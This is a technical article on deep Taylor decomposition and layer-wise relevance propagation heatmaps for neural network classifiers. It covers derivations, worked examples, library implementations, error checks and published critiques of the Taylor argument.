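The algebra up to this point is exact. The approximation is to treat $c_k$ and $d_k$ as constants while the activations move towards a root. The pooling ratio stays the same if all the activations in the pool are scaled by the same factor, but not if only one of them changes. The top-down term has $a_k$ in its denominator, and the relevances $R_m$ also depend on the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that both dependences are weak, but critics later disputed this.

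Once the two factors are constants, the one-layer derivation applies again. The sum $\sum_j a_j$ has only one admissible root, with every activation at zero, and expanding there gives

$$R_j = c_k\, d_k\, a_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}}\, R_k.$$

A pooling neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in its pool in proportion to their activations. With activations of 3 and 1, the shares are three quarters and one quarter, even if the pooling neuron passed on only the maximum. Samek and colleagues mention another option for max-pooling, which gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation.

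Each detection neuron now has the relevance

$$R_j = c_k\, d_k \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

a ReLU neuron multiplied by a positive constant. The constant makes the function steeper or flatter without moving its roots, and it cancels when one expresses the shares as fractions of $R_j$. The w²-, z⁺- and $z^B$-rules therefore apply in their old form.

Relevance is conserved exactly here because the fractions add up to one even when the approximation is poor, whereas the trained model conserves it only up to its fitting error. Adding up a heatmap's scores therefore cannot test the approximation. If $c_k$ and $d_k$ vary a lot, the scores still have the right sum and none are negative, but they are no longer the terms of a Taylor expansion of the actual relevance.

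### Why the z⁺-rule has to continue down to the pixels

The derivation began with a z⁺ step, which left the relevance as an activation times a positive factor. Repeating the argument one layer further down requires the relevance there to have the same form. The z⁺-rule ensures this because its numerator is $x_i w_{ij}^+$, so every share has the activation $x_i$ as a factor.

The w²-rule can assign relevance to an inactive neuron, as it did to the third input of the example neuron, because its shares don't depend on $x_i$. This positive relevance can't be written as an activation of zero times a constant, so it can't be carried to the layer below. The $z^B$-rule can also assign relevance to an input at zero, since that input can be far from its corner value. With the training-free model, Montavon and colleagues therefore require the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer, where the inputs are never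 negative anyway.

The relevance of a pixel does not need to be expanded any further, so it can take any form, and the choice of rule for the first layer depends only on which input values are admissible. That layer can use the $z^B$-rule if the inputs are bounded, or the $w^2$-rule if they are not.

### A two-layer example

A small network shows the whole procedure. The image is again (0.8, 0.2, 0), with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer has two neurons. E is the example neuron from before, with weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.1. F has weights (1, 1, −1) and no bias. Above them are two more ReLU neurons,

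$$G = \max(0,\; 2E + F - 0.5), \qquad H = \max(0,\; -E + F),$$

and the output is $G + H$. There is no pooling between the hidden layers, so the pooling ratio is 1 everywhere.

In the forward pass, E is 0.5 and F is 1. This gives $G = 1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and $H = -0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, for a score of 2. In the backward pass, G and H each receive relevance from the output equal to their own activation.

The z⁺-rule splits G's relevance of 1.5 between E and F. E contributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and F also contributes 1, so each receives 0.75. H's only positive weight is from F, so F receives all of H's 0.5. In total, E receives 0.75 and F receives 1.25.

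The last step uses the $z^B$-rule. E's numerators are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, as before, so it splits its relevance equally between the first two pixels. F's numerators are 0.8, 0.2 and 1. The third is 1 because that pixel has a negative weight and could rise from 0 to 1. F therefore gives the pixels 0.5, 0.125 and 0.625.

| Layer | Relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| G and H | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
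| E and F | 0.75 and 1.25 | 2 |
| Pixels | 0.875, 0.5 and 0.625 | 2 |

The example also lets us check the approximation that the top-down term is constant. E has a relevance of 0.75 and an activation of 0.5, so its top-down term is 1.5. The $z^B$-rule expands E at the root (0.55, 0.45, 0). There F is still 1, but G has fallen to 0.5, so the top-down term is $2 \times 0.5 / 1 = 1$. A Taylor expansion of E's actual relevance at this root would account for only 0.5 of the 0.75. Treating the term as constant distributes the missing 0.25 in the same proportions as the rest.

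That is a large error, but the layers here have only two neurons each. Samek and colleagues defend the constant by arguing that two nested sums weaken its dependence on any one activation. The outer sum runs over the neurons above, and the inner sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed each of them. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, one activation should matter much less than E's does here, unless a few neurons dominate the sums.

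### The original experiments on deep networks

Montavon and colleagues first tested the two relevance models on the pairs of handwritten digits from the one-layer experiment. The new network had 400 detection neurons, sum-pooled in groups of four into 100 units. These fed another 400 detection neurons, whose sum was the output. They trained a min-max model for the first layer on the relevance that the z⁺-rule had passed down through the second. They trained both the network and the min-max model for 300,000 steps, with 20 images per step. They used the $z^B$-rule to pass relevance from the first layer to the pixels.

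Sensitivity analysis and the Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps, and the expansion again failed to attribute much of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition gave complete heatmaps with both relevance models, and these resembled the heatmaps of the one-layer network. Plots of the summed relevance against the score showed that the trained model nearly conserved relevance and the training-free model conserved it fully. Neither model produced negative relevance scores.

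Montavon and colleagues judged the two models' heatmaps to be of similar quality. This suggests that treating the top-down term as a constant does not seriously harm the heatmaps, since otherwise one might expect the trained model, which fits the relevance directly, to do visibly better. However, they compared the heatmaps only by eye. The network also used sum-pooling, for which the pooling ratio is exactly 1, so the experiment could not test the other half of the approximation.

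The training-free model was then applied to CaffeNet and GoogleNet without changing either network, although two features of these networks did not fit the theory. It used the $z^B$-rule for the first convolutional layer and the $z^+$-rule for all layers above it.

Montavon and colleagues treated a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, which adds $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator of the z⁺-rule. If the example neuron had a bias of 0.2, its activation would be 0.8. The first input would contribute 0.8 and the bias 0.2, so the input would receive a relevance of 0.64 and the bias 0.16. This avoids assigning the bias's contribution to the inputs, but the pixel relevances then add up to less than the score.

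The other was normalization layers, which rescale activations. Montavon and colleagues bypassed them when propagating relevance back to the input, a shortcut not derived from a Taylor expansion. Samek and colleagues describe a cleaner treatment for batch normalization, a later and common type of normalization. After training, it amounts to a fixed scaling and shift, so one can merge it into the weights and biases of the neighbouring layer before computing any relevance.

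Montavon and colleagues took test photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons and showed eight of them with their heatmaps. The relevance lay on the shark's dorsal fin, the cat's head, the flame above the matchsticks and the wheels of the motorcycle. Where a photograph contained two frogs or two stupas, the heatmap highlighted both. Little relevance went to the grass behind the motorcycle or the wood grain behind the matches. The heatmaps worked less well for sheep against a background of the same colour and for a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the surroundings.

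The heatmaps for the two networks were very similar, though those for GoogleNet, the more accurate network, showed more relevance on the important parts. Montavon and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. It could also mean that the method is insensitive to differences between networks, and inspecting a few photographs by eye cannot show which explanation is right. The researchers did not measure how much relevance fell on the objects or test whether the score dropped when the relevant pixels changed.

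A close-up of the volcano photograph's heatmaps showed an unwanted grid pattern caused by the stride, the interval at which a convolutional layer applies its small filters across the image. The stride is four pixels in CaffeNet's first layer and two in GoogleNet's, and the grid was visible for both networks. Montavon and colleagues found that the older LRP rules produced sharper heatmaps with less of this artefact.

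The $z^B$-rule probably contributes to the grid. In mid-grey areas, it divides a neuron's relevance among the pixels in proportion to the absolute weights. Each filter therefore produces the same pattern wherever it is active in those areas, and the patterns repeat at intervals equal to the stride.

### Different rules at different depths

The same group later gave up the uniform z⁺-rule as its standard recipe for image classifiers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method, recommend choosing the rule according to the layer. Their scheme uses LRP-0 at the top of the network, the ε-rule in the middle and the γ-rule further down, with the $z^B$-rule for the pixels. Written as a formula, the γ-rule, the compromise between the z-rule and the z⁺-rule, is

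$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, provides code for LRP, which he revised in September 2019 to follow the overview. For the image classifier VGG-16 it assigns the rules as follows:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The three fully connected layers at the top | LRP-0 | None |
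| The upper six convolutional layers | ε-rule | ε is a quarter of the typical size of the layer's pre-activations |
| The six convolutional layers below them | γ-rule | γ = 0.25 |
| The first convolutional layer | $z^B$-rule | Black and white after normalisation |

The code treats max-pooling as average pooling. Under LRP-0, each neuron in the pool therefore receives relevance in proportion to its activation, as in the training-free model.

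Samek and colleagues give the reasons for this order. LRP-0 follows the function and its gradient closely, which suits the few simple layers near the output. Over many layers, shattered gradients make its heatmap noisy. The ε-rule suppresses relevance where a neuron's inputs contribute little or contradict each other, which makes the explanation sparser and more stable. In the lower convolutional layers, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the output, because its effect passes through so many nonlinear layers. Favouring positive contributions assigns relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels instead, which is more practical there. Pixel values can be negative, so they need their own rule.

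They also explain the order of the rules in Taylor terms, by how far each rule's reference point lies from the actual activations. LRP-0 corresponds to an expansion at the origin, which is far away and may therefore bring irrelevant factors into the comparison. The ε-rule expands at the activations scaled by $\epsilon/(a_j + \epsilon)$. For the example neuron with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this point is (0.4, 0.1, 0), half as far from the input as the origin is. The neuron still has an activation of 0.2 there, so the point is not a root, and the ε-rule absorbs exactly this amount. The γ-rule expands at a root, which for $\gamma = 1$ is (0.229, 0.129, 0). This root is 0.58 from the input, compared with 0.82 for the origin.

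All of these rules keep the form that the training-free model needs, since their numerators contain the activation $x_i$. Samek and colleagues extend the argument about nested sums to them. If relevance in one layer is roughly activation times a constant, then applying any of these rules gives relevance of roughly the same form in the layer below. At the output, relevance equals activation, so the constant is 1, and the argument can be repeated from there down to the bottom layer. Unlike under the z⁺-rule, the constant may become negative.

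In the two-layer example, changing the rule for G and H while keeping the $z^B$-rule at the pixels gives these results (with the biases left out of the denominators):

| Rule for G and H | E and F | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.875, 0.5 and 0.625 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.417 and 1.583 | 0.842, 0.367 and 0.792 |
| z | 0.25 and 1.75 | 0.825, 0.3 and 0.875 |

The difference comes from H, which E inhibits. The z-rule subtracts 0.5 from E's relevance for this inhibition, which the z⁺-rule leaves out. Under the z-rule, the black third pixel, which matters only through F, therefore replaces the first as the most relevant. So the rule in the hidden layers can change which pixel is most relevant, even when the rule at the pixels is the same.

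Including inhibitory contributions again also addresses a weakness of the uniform z⁺-rule, whose heatmaps can look nearly the same for different classes. However, the heatmaps are no longer guaranteed to be positive. Montavon applies the scheme to a photograph of a castle, for which VGG-16's highest score is 11.0, for "castle". The castle's outline has positive relevance, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left have negative relevance. The bounds in his code are exact, so these negative scores come from the hidden layers. With mixed rules, a negative pixel therefore no longer indicates that the bounds are wrong.

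He uses the same sequence of rules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits with an error of 1.6%. Two horizontal bars of background beside a 3 receive relevance, because ink there would turn the digit into an 8. So the $z^B$-rule can still show the importance of black pixels when the layers above use other rules.

Using different rules in different layers weakens one of the original claims for deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon and colleagues had presented it as a method without parameters to tune, unlike LRP with its heuristic choices. The mixed scheme requires values for ε and γ and a decision about which layers use which rule. Samek and colleagues argue that the rules no longer look heuristic, because each has its own reference point. But the theory justifies LRP-0, the ε-rule, the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule alike, so it does not determine which one to use in a given layer.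 As far as I can tell, that choice rests mostly on experience with image classifiers and is explained afterwards by the distances of the reference points.

Samek and colleagues say that other networks may need other combinations. They find the z⁺-rule somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers, but it performed better than mixed rules on the network that answers questions about coloured objects. The ε-rule worked well for text classification. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer, since it has no parameters, and searching over combinations only if there is an objective way to score the heatmaps. The software package Zennit offers ready-made combinations called "composites", including EpsilonPlusFlat, which is named after the ε-rule, the z⁺-rule and the flat rule.

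## How is it computed, and how does one notice an error?

Computing a heatmap takes six steps:

1. Choose the output neuron to explain, and remove the softmax so that the network returns class scores.
2. Run the network on the image and store the input of every layer.
3. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score, and that of all other output neurons to zero.
4. Go backwards through the network with the z⁺-rule, down to the first layer of neurons.
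5. Pass the relevance of these neurons to the pixels with the $z^B$-rule.
6. Add up the relevances of each pixel's three colour values.

The fractions in the rules do not depend on the relevance being divided, so doubling the starting relevance doubles the whole heatmap. RelevancePropagation.jl starts from 1 by default instead of from the score, and multiplying the heatmap by the score restores the usual scale. But starting from 1 hides the sign of the score, and deep Taylor decomposition is not defined for a negative output, as Alber (2019) points out in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*. The software will still draw an ordinary-looking heatmap for a class with a negative score, so checking the score first helps catch this error.

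### The algorithm for the first layer

In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues write the $z^B$-rule as a few matrix operations. Let $W$ contain the first layer's weights, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $W^+$ and $W^-$ be its positive and negative parts. The vectors $X$, $L$ and $H$ hold the pixel values and their lower and upper bounds, and $R$ holds the relevances of the neurons. The algorithm first computes

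$$N = R \oslash \big(W^\top X - (W^+)^\top L - (W^-)^\top H\big)$$

and then returns the relevances of the inputs,

$$X \odot (W N) - L \odot (W^+ N) - H \odot (W^- N),$$

where $\odot$ and $\oslash$ multiply and divide element by element. The first line divides each neuron's relevance by its total drop in pre-activation between the image and the minimum corner. The second multiplies the result by each input's part of the drop and adds up over the neurons.

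In the two-layer example, neurons E and F had relevances of 0.75 and 1.25, and the image was (0.8, 0.2, 0) with bounds of 0 and 1. Dividing the relevances by their denominators, 1.6 and 2, gives $N$ = (0.469, 0.625). The term with $X$ is (0.875, 0.031, 0), the term with $L$ is zero, and the term with $H$ is (0, −0.469, −0.625). Subtracting the $H$ term from the $X$ term gives (0.875, 0.5, 0.625), as before.

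For a convolutional layer, nobody would write out this matrix. The first layer of VGG-11 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, which makes 1,728 weights. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the full matrix would have about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. But multiplying by $W^\top$ is what the convolution does in a forward pass, and multiplying by $W$ is what it does to a gradient in a backward pass. Three forward passes and one backward pass therefore suffice:

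```
z = conv(x, W) - conv(l, W_plus) - conv(h, W_minus)
n = constant(R / z)
g_x, g_l, g_h = gradient(sum(z * n), (x, l, h))
R_pixels = x * g_x + l * g_l + h * g_h
```

`l` and `h` are whole images filled with the lower and upper bounds, and the convolutions leave out the bias. The minus signs in the first line carry over to the gradients, so the last line only adds. `n` must be treated as a constant, because otherwise `z * n` is `R`, which does not depend on the pixels, and the heatmap is zero everywhere.

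The z⁺-rule needs only one of the three forward passes, the one with the positive weights. Alber gives two Keras implementations of it. One writes out the backward step for two-dimensional convolutions and needs a second function for fully connected layers. The other uses automatic differentiation for that step and works for any kind of convolution.

An ordinary gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through each layer. The z⁺-rule adds a second forward pass, so a heatmap takes roughly one and a half times as much computation as a gradient. The first layer takes somewhat more, since its backward pass goes through three sets of weights. The forward passes for `l` and `h` are the same for every image with the same bounds, so one can compute them once and reuse them.

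Methods that query the network repeatedly are much slower. In Alber's examples, integrated gradients computes 32 gradients per image, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, uses 1,000 evaluations. Speed also depends on the implementation. Alber timed three related methods on 512 images with VGG-16. His code was up to 29 times faster than an older LRP toolbox on the same processor, and up to 510 times faster on a graphics card.

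### Batch normalization

To merge batch normalization into the layer before it, let $s_j$ be the fixed factor by which it scales a neuron's pre-activation and $t_j$ the constant it adds. The merged weights and biases are

$$w_{ij}' = s_j w_{ij}, \qquad b_j' = s_j b_j + t_j.$$

Leaving the normalization out of the relevance computation doesn't affect the network's output, but it can change the relevances. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights (−1, 1, −0.5) and no bias, and the normalization multiplies its output by −1 and subtracts 0.1. Merging the two gives the example neuron, with weights (1, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.1. For the image (0.8, 0.2, 0), the $z^B$-rule divides its relevance of 0.5 into 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Applied to the unmerged weights, the rule gives 0.111, 0.111 and 0.278. The black third pixel, which should receive nothing, now receives the most. The wrong relevances are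 still non-negative and have the right sum, so checking these two properties doesn't reveal the error.

This happens because a negative $s_j$ reverses the signs of the weights, which moves the minimum to the opposite corner. A positive $s_j$ would cancel from the fractions.

Libraries can do the merging, but the user has to request it. In RelevancePropagation.jl the function is `canonize`. Without it, the library's presets pass relevance through batch normalization unchanged, which is the error in the example. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes "canonizers" that keep the layers merged while the user computes heatmaps. It warns against saving the network then, since the file would contain the modified weights. Without a canonizer or a rule for the layer, Zennit uses the layer's ordinary gradient. The relevance of 0.5 in the example would then become −0.5, which is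 easy to notice.

Choices other than merging are defensible in some cases. Alber lists how the division of a network into components affects the explanation as an open question, and notes that one can even treat a single batch normalization as two linear layers.

### Biases, pooling and padding

Merging often produces positive biases, which absorb relevance because Montavon and colleagues add $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominators of both rules. The losses compound from layer to layer. If the biases absorbed 5% in each of VGG-16's 16 weighted layers, only 44% of the score would reach the pixels.

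At the first layer, this treatment also removes an advantage of the $z^B$-rule, which otherwise gives the same relevances however brightness is coded. Recoding the example neuron's pixels from 0 to 1 into −0.5 to 0.5 raised its bias from −0.1 to 0.15. With the extra term, the denominator grows from 1.6 to 1.75, and the relevance of each of the first two pixels falls from 0.25 to 0.229. The remaining 0.043 goes to the bias, although only the coding has changed. The formula for `ZBoxRule` in RelevancePropagation.jl avoids this because the bias appears in it once with a plus sign and once, split into its positive and negative parts, with a minus sign, so it cancels.

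For the z⁺-rule, Zennit keeps the positive bias in the denominator unless the option `zero_params='bias'` is used, which sets all biases to zero while relevance is computed. The first of Alber's two versions adds the bias to the denominator whatever its sign, and the second leaves it out. Adding a negative bias is a mistake because it makes the denominator too small. The example neuron would then pass on 0.571 instead of its 0.5.

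For max-pooling, Zennit uses the ordinary gradient, which assigns all the relevance to the largest activation. The training-free model instead divides relevance in proportion to the activations. Two programs can therefore produce different heatmaps even if they apply the same rules to the same network.

Many convolutional layers pad the edges of their input with zeros so that the filters can reach the border. This is harmless in the hidden layers, since the z⁺-rule assigns no relevance to an input of zero. In the first layer, the code above pads `x`, `l` and `h` alike, so all three are zero in the padding, which therefore receives no relevance.

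But if the padding is a separate layer before the convolution, the bounds also apply to the padded strip. Suppose the recoded example neuron is at the border, with pixels of 0.3 and −0.3 and padding as its third input. Its relevance is 0.75, and the padding receives 0.101 of it because zero lies above the lower bound of −0.5. This part is lost when the relevance returns to the unpadded image.

### Denominators of zero

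The proofs show that a denominator can be zero only if the neuron has no relevance. That is enough for the theory, but a computer evaluates zero divided by zero as "not a number". The backward pass spreads this value to every input of the neuron and on to the pixels. Neither the supplement's algorithm nor Alber's printed code guards against this division by zero.

The usual remedy is a stabilizer, a small constant added to the denominator. Zennit uses a default of one millionth for `ZBox` and gives it the sign of the denominator, so it never moves a negative denominator towards zero. If the denominator is exactly zero, the library tdhook, whose rules are adapted from Zennit's, uses a positive stabilizer. With correct bounds the $z^B$-rule's denominator is never negative, so the sign matters only if there is another error. The stabilizer absorbs a little relevance, less than a millionth of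 it when the denominator is 1.6.

### What the libraries do with the bounds

Three libraries offer the $z^B$-rule under different names:

| Library | How the user gives the bounds | First convolutional layer without the $z^B$-rule |
|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate | By choosing `deep_taylor.bounded`; the README explains neither the argument nor a default | `deep_taylor`; the README does not name the rule for the pixels |
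| Zennit | `ZBox(low, high)`, as two numbers or as tensors with one value per colour channel | Depends on the composite: z⁺-rule in `EpsilonPlus`, flat rule in `EpsilonPlusFlat` |
| RelevancePropagation.jl | `ZBoxRule(low, high)`, as two numbers or as two arrays of the input's size | Same as in Zennit for the presets of the same names |

Zennit's `ZBox` and `ZBoxRule` have no default bounds, so the user has to supply them to apply the $z^B$-rule. The risk is choosing a preset that omits this rule. Zennit then applies its own version of the z⁺-rule, which differs from the definition by Montavon and colleagues in that it accepts negative inputs and counts every positive product of input and weight, including products of two negative numbers. For the recoded image (0.3, −0.3, −0.5), the original formula gave relevances of 3, 0 and −2.5. Zennit's version gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the bias absorbs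 0.1. These relevances are much more sensible, but the user will not see a negative score that could reveal the missing bounds.

Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl both have a preset called `EpsilonGammaBox`, which takes the input bounds and applies the $z^B$-rule to the first layer. Zennit does this for both convolutional and fully connected layers, but RelevancePropagation.jl applies the ε-rule instead if the first layer is fully connected. If a model starts with a fully connected layer, as a simple digit classifier might, the bounds therefore have no effect in RelevancePropagation.jl, even when they are correct.

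iNNvestigate is the oldest of the three. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, presented it as a common interface to many methods. The copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate* has an example that applies plain `deep_taylor` to VGG-16, whose preprocessing in Keras makes many pixel values negative. Alber himself uses the bounded rule for the same network. The library works with TensorFlow 2.6 to 2.14 and requires the user to switch off eager execution, TensorFlow's normal mode. Ecosyste.ms counted no commits in the year before its last survey of the project.

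Where the documentation is silent, a test can show which rule a library applies to the pixels. The two-layer example is small enough to build in any of them. With the z⁺-rule above the first layer and a starting relevance of 2, the pixels should receive these relevances:

| Rule at the first layer | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z^B$, bounds 0 and 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| $z^B$, bounds −3 and 3 | 0.827 | 0.659 | 0.514 |
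| z⁺ | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| w² | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If the library starts from 1, all the values are half as large.

### Checks on a real network

On a large network nobody knows the right answer in advance, but five checks catch most of the errors described so far:

| Check | What should hold | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the relevances in every layer | Equal to the starting relevance, except for what biases and stabilizers absorb | Unmerged batch normalization, relevance lost in padding, a forgotten branch |
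| Smallest pixel score | Zero or more, apart from rounding | Bounds that exclude some pixels, or a negative starting relevance |
| Smallest and largest input in each colour channel | Inside the bounds, and close to them over many images | Bounds in the wrong units |
| Pre-activation of each active first-layer neuron at its minimum corner | Zero or less | A box without a root for that neuron |
| Heatmaps for two classes | Different | A starting relevance on the wrong outputs |

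All of these checks require the raw relevance scores. The iNNvestigate example divides the finished heatmap by its largest absolute score before drawing it, which is common practice. After this scaling, a heatmap whose scores are all half as large as they should be looks the same as a correct one.

Summing the relevances in every layer, not just at the pixels, shows where an error occurs. It also helps to record how much relevance each bias absorbs, since adding these amounts back should restore the total. Any relevance still missing has another cause. In networks such as ResNet, where a layer's output goes to two places, the code may be failing to add together the relevances that return from both.

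The smallest score can help test the bounds only if the hidden layers use the z⁺-rule. Neither this score nor a check that every input lies within the bounds can detect bounds that are too wide, so the third check uses many images.

The fourth check takes almost no extra work. The pre-activation at the minimum corner is the sum of the two forward passes with the bounds, plus the bias. If the bounds are the same across each colour channel, this sum is the same wherever the filter is applied, except next to the padding, so the check on VGG-11 needs only 64 numbers for the interior of every image. When the lower bounds are negative and the upper ones positive, as after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, only a large positive bias can make one of these numbers positive.

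The last check is to explain the same image twice, for two classes with positive scores. If the heatmaps are identical up to a constant factor, the starting relevance is the first thing to examine. Several code examples in Zennit's guide set it to 1 for all outputs, so code copied from them produces a single heatmap for all the classes together. Heatmaps that are only similar are harder to interpret, because the z⁺-rule can produce them even when the code is correct.

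## Is the Taylor argument sound?

A heatmap can pass all five checks even if its scores are not the terms of any Taylor expansion. Sixt and Landgraf therefore examined the derivation itself and concluded that deep Taylor decomposition either reduces to a form of gradient times input or permits almost any explanation. They also concluded that its roots often lie where Taylor's theorem does not allow them.

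### Where a root may lie

A first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the input's linear region, and these regions are small. Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge them, although it was supposed to avoid the problems caused by their size. When relevance is conserved, a layer's relevances add up to the score, so wherever all of them are linear functions of the layer's activations, the score is linear too. The area in which all the relevances can be expanded exactly therefore lies inside one linear region of the score.

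A point with a score of zero is not necessarily a valid root. Sixt and Landgraf give the counterexample of a neuron with a bias of −1. Its output and gradient are both zero at the origin, so the origin lies in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

However, the proposition's condition is stricter than necessary for expanding a single neuron's relevance. In the toy network that adds up neurons A and B, the gradient of the score at the image (1, 1) is (3, 2). At A's nearest root, (0.2, 0.6), B is off and the gradient is only (2, 1), so the root is outside the image's linear region. The expansion of A is still exact, because A's slope stays constant between the image and the root, and B has no influence on A's relevance. The proposition covers all the relevances of a layer together, but each root only has to suit the one relevance that the method expands there. Deep Taylor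 decomposition is therefore exact for a network with a single hidden layer and a summed output.

A second hidden layer changes this, because a neuron's relevance then depends on the neurons above it. In the two-layer example, with hidden neurons E and F below G and H, the $z^B$-rule expands F at the root (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). H switches off just over halfway from the image to this root. F received all of H's relevance, so F's relevance function changes along the way. At the root, the function's slope with respect to F's activation is only 0.444, and a first-order expansion there accounts for 0.444 out of F's relevance of 1.25.

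The corresponding figure for E was 0.5 out of 0.75. Expanding the actual relevances of E and F would thus explain 0.944 of the score of 2. The rest reaches the pixels only because the training-free model treats each neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. E's root is at the very edge of the image's linear region, with G and H still active, so leaving the region cannot be the cause of E's shortfall. E's relevance under the z⁺-rule is

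$$R_E = \frac{2E\,(2E + F - 0.5)}{2E + F},$$

which is curved even where the network is linear. A root inside the right region is therefore not enough to make the multi-layer expansion exact.

### Constant roots lead back to the gradient

Sixt and Landgraf next ask what happens if the roots do not change when the input changes slightly. One could, for example, search for one root in each linear region and use it for every input there. Write $R_j(x)$ for the relevance of neuron $j$ as a function of the inputs, and $\tilde x^{(j)}$ for its root. The exact recursion, without the training-free model, assigns input $i$

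$$R_i(x) = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)}\big).$$

At the output, the relevance is the score, so its slope is the slope of the score. Suppose that in some layer the slopes of the relevances still add up to the slope of the score:

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

With constant roots, each relevance is linear within the region, and only the factor $x_i$ in $R_i$ changes with the input. Differentiating gives

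$$\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

while the slope of $R_i$ with respect to every other input is zero. The relevances one layer further down thus have the same property, and the argument can continue to the pixels. If the neurons of the first layer share one root $\tilde x$, the result is

$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

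Sixt and Landgraf's formula adds a constant, the relevance at $\tilde x$, which is zero if $\tilde x$ is a true root. If the neurons have different constant roots, the result is gradient times input minus a constant for each pixel.

The two-layer example has such a root at (0.267, 0.1, 0.2), where G and H are both zero. The gradient at the image is (3, 1, −1.5), which gives relevances of 1.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Expanding the whole network once at the same point gives the same three numbers, so going layer by layer adds nothing and brings back the shattered gradients that the method was meant to avoid.

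### What a moving root permits

The published rules escape this result because their roots move with the input. The z⁺-rule, for instance, lowers the active inputs by a fraction that depends on their values. Sixt and Landgraf's third proposition shows that the root's own derivative then enters the calculation. For an output neuron with weights $w_k$, the relevance of hidden neuron $k$ is $w_k(a_k - \tilde a_k)$, and its slope with respect to activation $a_i$ is

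$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_i} = w_k\left(\delta_{ki} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_k}{\partial a_i}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ki}$ is 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. The next expansion uses this slope. The theory restricts where the root may be, but not how it moves.

A small network shows how much freedom this leaves. Two hidden neurons each copy one pixel, so $a_1 = x_1$ and $a_2 = x_2$, and the output is $\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$. For the image (1, 1), the output is 1. The table compares two ways of choosing the output neuron's root, which give the same point for this image.

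| Root as a function of the activations | Root at the image | Relevance functions | Relevance of the neurons | Relevance of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | $a_1 - 0.25$ and $a_2 - 0.75$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| $(a_1 - a_2 + 0.25,\; a_2 - a_1 + 0.75)$ | (0.25, 0.75) | $a_2 - 0.25$ and $a_1 - 0.75$ | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

In the second row, the relevance of neuron 1 depends only on $a_2$, so its relevance of 0.75 goes to pixel 2, even though the neuron isn't connected to that pixel. Both heatmaps are conservative and positive. Every root is a possible image and lies in or on the edge of the image's linear region, and none of the expansions has a residual. Yet the more relevant pixel differs between the two heatmaps. Other moving roots would divide the relevance differently, which is why Sixt and Landgraf say the theory can justify any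 explanation.

The contrived root in the second row does not correspond to any published rule. The training-free model also rules out the swap, since it treats neuron 1's relevance as $0.75\,a_1$ and passes all of it to pixel 1. However, this treatment leaves out how the root moves, a simplification that does not follow from Taylor's theorem. The proof of Sixt and Landgraf's general formula also has a gap. It drops second derivatives because a ReLU network has none within a linear region, but relevance functions can have them, as the curved relevance of E shows. The swap does not depend on this step because all its functions are linear, and curvature only adds to the error of a first-order expansion.

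*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the z⁺-rule can be computed as gradient times input after modifying the derivative of each linear layer. The Taylor argument would have to justify that modification, since it is how the rule differs from using the ordinary gradient.

With a modified derivative, the heatmap can also change when the function stays the same. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to rebuild a classifier so that the z⁺-rule moves nearly all relevance to image regions that have no influence on the score. The rebuilt classifier has an extra layer with neurons that respond to these regions but cancel each other at the output. For example, suppose an output neuron receives 1 from relevant evidence, and two added neurons contribute 9 and −9, which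 leaves the score at 1. The z⁺-rule counts only the positive contributions, 1 and 9, so it assigns 90% of the relevance to the added neuron that contributes 9. A Taylor expansion of the whole network at a fixed root would not change, because the score and its gradient stay the same.

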